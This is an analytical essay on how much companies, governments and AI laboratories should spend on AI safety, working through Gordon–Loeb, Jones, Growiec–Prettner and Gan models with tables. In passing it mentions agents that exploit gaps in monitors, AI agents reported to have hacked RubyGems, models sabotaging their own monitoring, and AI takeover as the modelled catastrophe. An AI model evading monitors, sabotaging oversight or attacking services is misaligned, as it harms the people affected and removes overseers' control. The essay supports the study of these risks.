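To find the best z, differentiate with respect to z and set the result to zero. Writing S′ for the rate at which S changes as z rises, this gives

−S′(z, v)L = 1.

S′ is negative because spending lowers the probability. The condition means the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If even the first dollar would save less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

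For an example, let S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how well the spending works. Suppose v is 0.5, L is $100 million, and α is 0.1 with z in millions of dollars. The condition becomes

αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α = (√5 − 1)/0.1 ≈ 12.4.

The company should spend about $12.4 million, or 25% of its expected loss of $50 million.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus remaining loss |
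|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |
| $5 million | 33% | $33.3 million | $38.3 million |
| $12.4 million | 22% | $22.4 million | $34.7 million |
| $25 million | 14% | $14.3 million | $39.3 million |
| $50 million | 8% | $8.3 million | $58.3 million |

With the best possible budget, the company still has a 22% chance of a breach. It could cut the chance to 8%, but the extra protection would cost more than it saved.

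A greater threat doesn't always justify a larger budget, either. If AI-assisted attackers raised v from 0.5 to 0.8, the best budget would rise to $18.3 million. If they instead made each dollar of defence half as effective, reducing α to 0.05, the best budget would fall to $11.6 million, even though the company would be worse off.

Gordon and Loeb's most quoted result is that, for the two families of functions they studied, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. The function in the example belongs to the first family, and its formula limits the best budget to 25% of the expected loss. In the second family, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If every $1 million removed about 5% of it, our company should spend $18.4 million, almost exactly 37% of its expected loss.

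The ceiling holds more generally as long as no dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget, z. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it removes 1/R of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so the original expected loss was at least R × e^(z/R). The best budget is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R) of the original expected loss, which never exceeds 1/e.

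The ceiling is a share of expected loss, while the surveys report security spending as a share of the IT budget. Two companies might each spend $9 million of a $100 million IT budget on security, matching ENISA's 9%. With v and α as in the example, the first should spend $12.4 million if a breach would cost it $100 million, and the second should spend $4.1 million if a breach would cost it $40 million. The first would then be spending $3.4 million too little and the second $4.9 million too much.

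### Where the ceiling fails

Returns on protection don't always diminish from the first dollar. Kjell Hausken showed in 2006 that the 37% ceiling can fail with other plausible functions, including one in which early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a great deal, and returns diminish only after that. The same year, Jan Willemson constructed a function for which the best budget was 50% of the expected loss. Willemson also showed that slightly relaxing Gordon and Loeb's assumptions could bring the best budget arbitrarily close to 100%.

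Suppose attackers can enter a company through any of its systems, so securing only some of them just sends the attackers to the others. A breach would cost the company $100 million, and securing every system costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 5%. That saves $45 million on average, so the company should spend the $40 million, which is 80% of its expected loss of $50 million. A budget of $18 million would satisfy the 37% rule but would not reduce the chance of a breach.

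Spending on AI safety could well have returns of this kind. A monitor with a few gaps may be of little use against an agent that can find them, and research often produces nothing usable until someone solves the whole problem. Nobody has measured the shape of these returns well enough to know whether the ceiling applies.

### From one company's losses to everyone's

In the original model, L includes only the company's own losses. Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou extended the model in 2015 to count harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data is stolen. They found that the best security budget for society exceeds the best one for the company by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders.

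The next table keeps the same formula, with v at 0.5 and α at 0.1, and changes only the harm.

| Harm from a breach | Best budget | Share of total expected loss | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, all borne by the company | $12.4 million | 25% | 22% |
| The same, plus $900 million borne by outsiders | $60.7 million | 12% | 7% |
| The same, plus $9.9 billion borne by outsiders | $214 million | 4% | 2% |

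When outsiders bear $900 million of the harm, a company that considers only its own losses still spends just $12.4 million, a fifth of what would be best for society. Its next dollar would save the company one dollar and save everyone combined, including the company, ten. As the harm grows, the best budget rises but becomes a smaller share of the expected loss, so a low percentage of a very large expected loss isn't necessarily a sign of neglect.

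When deciding how much to spend, AI laboratories probably leave out more of the harm than most companies do. In September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code. Much of the harm from an incident like that falls on the service and its users. In a catastrophe, a laboratory, like the hypothetical chemical firm, could lose no more than it is worth, but economists' estimates of the loss to society are far higher.

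A company's rule also undervalues research. The Gordon–Loeb model describes a company buying existing protection, so it treats α as fixed, but research can raise α. If α rose from 0.1 to 0.4, our original company would need to spend only $8.7 million, and its spending plus remaining losses would fall from $34.7 million to $19.9 million. The discovery would be worth up to $14.9 million a year to that company. If a thousand similar companies could use it, it would be worth up to $14.9 billion a year, but no single company would pay close to that much, for the same reason that drug companies leave much basic research to the state.

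Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the model to consider how much to spend on controlling what AI agents do. This is a natural use, because such controls are a form of security. But v, L and α are hard to estimate even for ordinary breaches, which happen often enough to count, and there is no record from which to estimate any of them for an AI catastrophe.

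Even with good estimates, the ceiling could only help to show that a budget is too large. A company that spends nothing is under the ceiling of 37% of its expected loss. So is the company that spends $12.4 million, or 2.5% of the total expected loss, when society would want it to spend $60.7 million.

For AI, we may not even be able to tell whether a laboratory's spending is above or below the ceiling. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on safety and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of that disaster is 1% a year, the ceiling is $3.7 billion and the laboratory is well below it. If the chance is 0.1%, the ceiling is $370 million and the laboratory spends almost three times that, which is too much if the ceiling applies.

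## Expected damage: what cost-benefit models say society should pay

A laboratory that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster has little financial reason to count losses beyond its own. A government has good reason to count everyone's, so some economists have asked what a whole society should pay to reduce the risk from AI. Their answers range from around 1% of GDP to most of what people consume. The answers depend on what lives are worth, for which there is good evidence; how likely a disaster is, for which there is expert opinion; and how far money can reduce the risk, for which there is almost nothing.

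### The price of a small risk

A government deciding whether to build a crash barrier has to compare money with lives. It usually uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is different from the amount people would pay to save a particular person, whose relatives might pay everything they have.

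Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

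These studies concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, but the AI risks that economists discuss are at least a hundred times greater. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one of 1 in 100. A model of AI risk therefore has to account for each additional dollar being harder to give up than the last.

### From one life to 5% of GDP

Jones begins by valuing a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the disaster could happen at any time within the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that period, each paying $5,000 a year. This is between 5% and 6% of GDP per person, though Jones puts it at 5%.

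The 1% is a deliberately cautious figure. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. An AI risk of 1% would seem to justify giving up more. The comparison shows that a society will accept large economic losses to avoid deaths, but Jones acknowledges that nobody showed 4% to be the right amount, and the pandemic was fairly short. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published discussion of Jones's paper, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevented human extinction would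 benefit every other country too.

The calculation also leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. People might pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1% risk, but no one is offering a way to eliminate it at that price.

### Jones's model

The full model adds the effect of spending. A planner acts for a typical person with income y, and divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. Extinction either happens or doesn't, once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. The planner maximises

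u(c) + [1 − δ(x)]βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life. The factor β, slightly below one, gives less weight to the future. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is what that dollar adds to the expected value of staying alive. The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending has the same structure, but the potential loss is a company's loss instead of a life.

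If s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so at $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years. Using what seem to be low values for all three, Jones multiplies an effectiveness of 0.01 by a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, and gets 1.8% of GDP.

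A more exact answer requires a formula for how risk falls as spending rises. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on it.

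| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Part of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk is realised | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It never fell below 5% when Jones changed one assumption at a time.

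Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing each assumption at random from its range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them, zero in 33%, and above zero but below 1% in only about 2%.

The model produces so few small budgets because, as in the Gordon–Loeb model, the best budget is zero if the first dollar isn't worth spending. This happens, for example, when the risk is 0.1% or when spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Once the first dollar is clearly worthwhile, the best budget rises quickly, because a life is worth so many years of consumption that a small increase in the chance of survival can justify a large sacrifice in consumption.

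That is also why Jones can justify spending at least 1% of GDP in most runs without counting future generations. V includes only the remaining lives of people alive now. Giving some weight to one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the share of runs with a budget of at least 1% from 65% to 84%.

### Counting the cost of all ten years

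The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's opening calculation. In that calculation, completely removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, so society should spend at most $10,000 per person a year for ten years, or about 12% of GDP. Yet the baseline budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, about $134,000 per person in total, and it removes only a third of the risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

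The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation counts ten years of spending toward reducing the risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Including all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's 15.8% would then be the answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%.

The table shows the best annual budget, as a share of GDP, for several levels of risk and effectiveness, using Jones's baseline for the other assumptions. The first column gives the risk that produces each budget in Jones's equation, and the second gives the risk that produces the same budget when the cost of all ten years is counted.

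| Risk, Jones's equation | Risk, all ten years' cost | A year's GDP eliminates 5% of removable risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 0% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 16.3% |

As with security, more effective spending can call for a smaller budget. In the last two rows, the budget is smaller at 80% than at 50%.

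With the corrected cost and Jones's baseline assumptions, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. No spending is worthwhile unless the risk is above roughly 2.4%. By a rough recalculation, some spending would be worthwhile in about 15% of the simulated runs, instead of 67%. If the risk could be as high as 10%, the share would be about half.

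So Jones's conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios doesn't hold for the risks Jones assumed. It is more plausible for the risks AI researchers reported. At a 5% risk, the lower of the two survey medians, the corrected budget is 8.3% of GDP under Jones's other baseline assumptions.

### How much risk is the reward worth?

Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider whether they should. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

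In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work and takes over society's main decisions. The economy can then grow by 30% a year if the AI's goals match human interests, but everyone dies if they don't. Without a takeover there is no such risk, but growth stays at 1.75% a year. Growiec and Prettner calculate the risk of immediate extinction at which a planner who cares about everyone would be indifferent between the two paths.

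The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The results below use a 3% annual discount rate for future satisfaction.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic, so their main threshold is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives it as 0.0028%, which is a misprint.)

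At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, so enormous wealth can compensate for a large risk. At 1.5, satisfaction has an upper limit, and people today already have more than 99% of it in this model. AI can add less than 1%, however rich it makes them, so they won't accept much risk of losing everything.

But the distance from that limit depends on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The paper's results imply that this level is roughly $1 a year, or about 1/47,000 of today's consumption. If it were $1,000 a year instead, people today would have about 85% of the maximum, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. The 0.28% threshold is therefore much less certain than it looks.

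Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development, and ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain of a good outcome. Here they use a risk aversion of 1. If AI raised growth to 30% and the discount rate was 3%, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

They would also pay a great deal to avoid much smaller risks. One case combines a 1% chance of immediate extinction with a 1% chance that AI starts out safe but causes extinction fifty years later. People would give up at least 10% of their consumption to avoid these risks at every growth rate and discount rate in the paper, and 25% if growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%.

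Growiec and Prettner's answer is larger than Jones's partly because they calculate the most that is worth paying to eliminate the risk. Jones calculates the best amount to spend when each dollar removes only some of the risk and the last dollars remove little. They also count a larger loss from extinction. Jones values the rest of a present person's life at about 180 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's example also includes the loss of an endless future of rapid growth, for a total worth about 690 years of today's consumption.

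People who expect extinction may care less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines extinction risk as a source of impatience and concludes that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. Impatience can have a large effect. In the case with two 1% risks and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% reduces what people would pay from 52% of consumption to 18%.

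Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in safety research "colossal", but they cite spending and staffing figures for 2020 and 2022. Anthropic's safety research alone now probably uses $1 billion to $2 billion of compute a year. Still, that is about 0.005% of US GDP, so newer figures would not change their conclusion if we accept the rest of the model.

### Other people's lives

One extension of Jones's model adds concern for people in other countries, using foreign aid spending to estimate how much a country values their lives. In the model, a planner divides income between consumption, aid that saves lives now, and AI safety, which protects about eight billion people at once. Counting people abroad raises the best AI safety budget from Jones's rough 1.8% of GDP to 4%. Because the new estimate builds on the 1.8% figure, it has the same mismatch of units, and over a ten-year period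 the two figures would be nearer 0.2% and 0.4%.

The inference from aid budgets is also fragile. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Counting the other eight billion people would double that total only if the US government valued each of their lives at more than $400,000. If a government stops giving aid while another $5,000 would save a life, its budget seems to imply a far lower value. The extension argues that aid understates how much people care about strangers. That may be true, since voters may not know how cheaply aid can save lives or may doubt that it does, but it would make aid budgets a poor measure of altruism.

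Chevalier uses asteroid defence as a more direct sign of what governments will pay to prevent extinction. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. By Chevalier's rough estimate, about $3 billion of US spending reduced the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That prevents about 4,080 deaths on average, at around $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the value per life Jones's model would use.

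The government stopped adding money for asteroid defence at a point where saving one more life would have cost much less than it pays to save a life on the roads. The road figure may still be right for extinction, and the government may be spending too little on asteroids, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or that countries may be relying on one another to pay. Either problem could also affect spending on AI safety. The asteroid example is better evidence of what governments are likely to spend than of what they should spend.

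### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual method of cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans can be calculated in four steps.

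1. The catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start but the benefit comes ten years later, and the discount rate is 7%, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

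The package passes the cost-benefit test, even though the last two steps use assumptions that make passing harder. About 80% of the benefit would go to people already alive. The benefits are more than twenty times the cost with the central value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate.

However, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, or about $1 billion a year. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The analysis therefore can't show that society should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety. It does imply that, at $646 billion per 0.1 percentage points, spending $10 billion on the AI measures is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That seems a low requirement, though nobody has shown that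 any particular programme meets it.

Spending 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year, would cost $3.1 trillion over a decade. To pass the same test, it would have to cut the risk by far more, about half a percentage point, or about 0.2 points using the central value of life and the 3% discount rate.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out most of the value of future generations. They argue that a government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and voters are likely to accept it because it is based on what they would pay for their own safety.

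### Is the probability more than a guess?

Critics object that the risk of an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgement, because there are no past cases from which to estimate it. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect run from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research. Surveys don't settle the matter, because researchers' answers can change a great deal with the wording of the question. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also objects that this kind of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it might not, misalignment is more likely than disaster.

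A government can't avoid making a judgement about the risk, because a decision to spend nothing also rests on an assumption about it. But this doesn't make the estimates any better. Reasonable people disagree about the risk by more than the difference between 2% and 5%. With the corrected cost and Jones's other baseline assumptions, a 2% risk justifies no spending and a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP.

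### Would the money reduce the risk?

The effectiveness of spending is even less certain. In slides for a talk in August 2025, Jones called the calculation based on the value of life "incomplete so far" and asked how effective mitigation is. No experiment or historical record supports the range of values in the simulations. Half of the runs assume that spending a year's GDP would remove at least half of the removable risk. If 5% is more realistic, most of the runs are much too optimistic about what spending can achieve.

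A very high willingness to pay is not evidence that anything worth buying exists. A patient with a fatal disease might pay $1 million for a cure, but that doesn't make an untested treatment worth $1 million. Growiec and Prettner's result that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption has the same limitation, because it assumes that the payment works.

Spending can still be worthwhile even if it might not work. Suppose the risk is 10%, and there is an even chance that spending works as well as in Jones's baseline or does nothing. With the corrected cost, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP, about half the 15.8% that would be best if the spending were certain to work. If the chance that it works is below about 24%, the best budget is zero. A sensible government could also start with a smaller programme and learn from the results, which a model with only one decision doesn't allow.

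Safety spending could also increase the risk, because some of it makes models easier to sell, and the extra revenue may pay for more capability research. If $1 billion of research reduced the risk by 0.02 percentage points directly but added 0.03 points by speeding up AI development, society would be better off keeping the money. Jones's simulations exclude this possibility because they restrict the effectiveness of spending to zero or above.

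This is a good argument against funding everything labelled as safety, but it is weaker against work with few commercial uses, such as testing whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring. Companies already have a reason to fund methods that make their products easier to sell, so governments and donors can concentrate on work that companies would neglect.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

Comparing AI safety with global health requires the cost of saving a life through each. Effective global health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. The cost through AI safety depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. Jones's value of $10 million per life is what Americans would pay to save one of their own, so dividing it by $5,000 doesn't show that money for AI safety would do 2,000 times as much good in global health.

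Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs $400 billion. Reducing the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives on average, at $80,000 per life worldwide. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. A donor who values every life equally and accepts these figures should give to the health charities first.

For a US government that counts only American lives, the cost at 0.1 percentage points is about $2.2 million per life, well below the $7 million or more it accepts for road safety measures. The objection is therefore strong for an impartial donor but weak for a national government, unless that government is willing to move the money to foreign health programmes.

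AI safety spending might still save lives more cheaply than the package as a whole. To match $5,000 per life, $10 billion would have to save two million lives on average, which means reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill five billion people by 0.04 percentage points. Some AI safety researchers would consider a reduction that large likely, but there is no good way to check. Health charities have measured results, although they couldn't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year at the same price per life.

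### Spending that isn't research

Spending in Jones's model means anything society gives up to reduce the risk, and safety research is only one use for it. In the slides, Jones also suggests slowing AI development, concentrating on narrower systems such as those for medical research, and taxing the chips that AI runs on. In the Covid comparison, nearly all the "spending" was lost output. If slower AI development left GDP 1% lower, that would count as spending 1% of GDP, even if none of it went to safety research.

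People often treat the whole amount, 1% of US GDP, as a funding gap for safety work. It is only about 150 to 300 times what Anthropic alone probably spends on safety compute, and including other laboratories would make the gap smaller. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an anonymous forum post (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), nevertheless used Jones's paper to argue that the field needed over a thousand times more money. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.)

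It is hard to see how safety research could use 1% of US GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher, that would pay for 310,000 people, while the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers in 2025. Compute could absorb much more money than salaries, but only if there were enough useful experiments to run.

Jones also doesn't say who should pay. In an interview with Gilson, Jones described the race between laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. Chevalier sees a similar problem between countries, which can leave safety research to others or attract business from countries that restrict AI. A laboratory can't solve either problem by changing the share of its own resources that it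 devotes to safety. Even if 1% of GDP is the right total for society, the laboratory still has to decide how much of its compute to use for safety research, and for that it needs to know what the next unit of compute would achieve there and elsewhere.

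## Dividing a laboratory's compute: a model of the safety share

If a laboratory wants more compute for safety research and can't get more chips quickly, it has to take the compute from its customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two options.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do a laboratory's machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratory starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. If it keeps that split, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe, meaning that humans permanently lose control of AI, is 75%. Gan also reports results with this probability set at 25%.

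A regulator then changes the split to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

These are shares of all the laboratory's compute. The starting 5% would be about 9% of R&D compute alone, somewhat more than Anthropic's 6%.

### Capability, knowledge and danger

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. Its speed is

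dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the laboratory's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. Compute doubles every six months. The factor φ rises tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. The square root means that four times as much research compute only doubles the speed.

Suppose the laboratory halves its capability research, from 50% of compute to 25%. The square root of its compute doubles every 12 months, so at the original share it finishes after accumulating 2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83 units of research capacity. At half the share it needs √2 times as much, or 2.59 units, so it finishes after T months, where 2^(T/12) − 1 = 2.59. The takeoff period therefore lasts about 22.1 months, a delay of only about four months. If compute were not growing, the period would last √2 times as long, or 25.5 months.

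Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/5%)],

where s is the safety share and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory learns something just by studying the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 20% makes knowledge grow 1.5 times as fast.

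The danger at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly risk of having a model of a given capability, and k is the risk of training a more capable one. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard by 64%. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

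Slowing capability research therefore has two opposite effects on risk. The laboratory knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger.

### What customers' compute can buy

In Gan's main comparison, the regulator can take away 11.5% of the value customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. This value rises with the square root of customers' compute, because each extra unit goes to a less valuable use. An 11.5% loss therefore leaves customers with 0.885², or about 78%, of their original share, which is about 35.2% of compute. Capability research stays at 50%, and safety research gets the remaining 14.77%.

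With those shares throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. The regulator can reduce it further, for the same loss of service, by concentrating safety research near the start. The best schedule Gan found begins with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This schedule lowers the probability from 75% to 51%, and from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case.

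Early safety research takes less away from customers because the laboratory then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. It also protects against nearly all the danger, three quarters of which comes in the last three months.

A simpler schedule works almost as well. The laboratory puts 25.8% of its compute into safety for about the first year, then returns to 5%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 52.1%. An outsider measuring the safety share would find it generous in month 6 and low in month 15, although the laboratory had followed the same sensible plan throughout.

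Larger sacrifices reduce the risk further, with diminishing returns. In this table, capability research keeps 50% of compute, and the shares are for a constant split.

| Value customers lose | Customers' share | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe, constant split | Probability of catastrophe, best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 5% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
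| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

### Who should give up the compute?

Taking compute from capability research also harms customers, because they get better models later. It also delays the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and frees half of the laboratory's chips. If customers can use those chips, their share of the compute rises to 95%, so each month of delay postpones a large gain. Delay harms them much less if they can't use the chips.

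The next table converts Gan's results into the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety research, once safety has 14.77%.

| Source of the extra compute | Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Value customers lose | Fall per 1% of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it later frees | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
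| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

The laboratory should take compute for safety research from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of its compute after the takeoff period, and from capability research if they can use less. At 63.5%, the two sources are equally good.

The 63.5% applies only to Gan's starting split and valuation of services, and real laboratories differ enough to change the answer. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use later. The closeness of 64% to 63.5% is a coincidence. According to Anthropic's registration statement, at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that Anthropic should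 fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. That seems reasonable but not certain, because the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI's R&D fell from about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

The threshold is also very sensitive to how quickly extra service loses value. If value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, taking compute from capability research always loses less value than taking it from customers, and the reverse is true if value rises in direct proportion to compute. Studies of what people pay for language models suggest that extra service loses value quickly, which favours taking compute from capability research, but those studies only cover short-run responses.

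At the 11.5% budget, choosing the wrong source matters less than choosing the wrong schedule. Even when customers can't use the freed chips, letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the best schedule by only 0.9 points. The improvement grows to 8.5 points if capability research starts with 65% of compute.

Gan's model has no prices, so customers contribute to safety research only by receiving less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), however, describes businesses that suffer losses when a model is unsafe and will therefore pay higher fees for a safer one. Competition between those businesses generally leads the AI provider to invest more in safety. A laboratory could use the fees to buy extra chips for safety research. Gan excludes this by fixing the amount of compute in advance, which is realistic over a few months, since laboratories order most of their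 compute long before they use it, but less realistic over several years. Customers would also pay only to avoid their own losses, so the fees would not cover protecting everyone else.

### One worked example behind the numbers

Gan took the main risk figures from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They said they were highly uncertain and offered their numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. Regulation that limits each company's assessed risk lowers the chance to 40%. Gan's 12-month limit on delay is based on their estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

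The value of σ, the productivity of safety research, has no independent source. Gan chose the value that would make a 12-month pause at the start reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Lifland and colleagues gave the 40% figure for a system of regulation, so applying it to a pause is Gan's assumption. With this value of σ, the best schedule lowers the risk to 51%. It would lower the risk to 58% if the pause reduced it only to 50%, and to 43% if the pause reduced it to 30%.

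The 50%, 5% and 45% shares are also assumptions, as are the tenfold rise in research speed and the equal split of danger between having capable models and training new ones. The 25% case uses an estimate of the probability of AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters.

Gan assumes that safety research is far more effective than Jones does. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's US GDP removes a quarter of the extinction risk, while in Gan's, moving about 10% of one laboratory's compute into safety removes 38% of the total hazard. At Anthropic's latest pace of spending, 10% of its compute would cost about $4 billion a year, and US GDP is several thousand times that. Neither economist measured the effect of safety research, and the gap between their assumptions shows how little is known about it.

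### Which results survive other assumptions

Giving safety research more compute reduces the risk in every version of the model below, but by very different amounts. The extra compute comes from customers, and the safety share is a constant 14.5%.

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe with a 5% safety share | With a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
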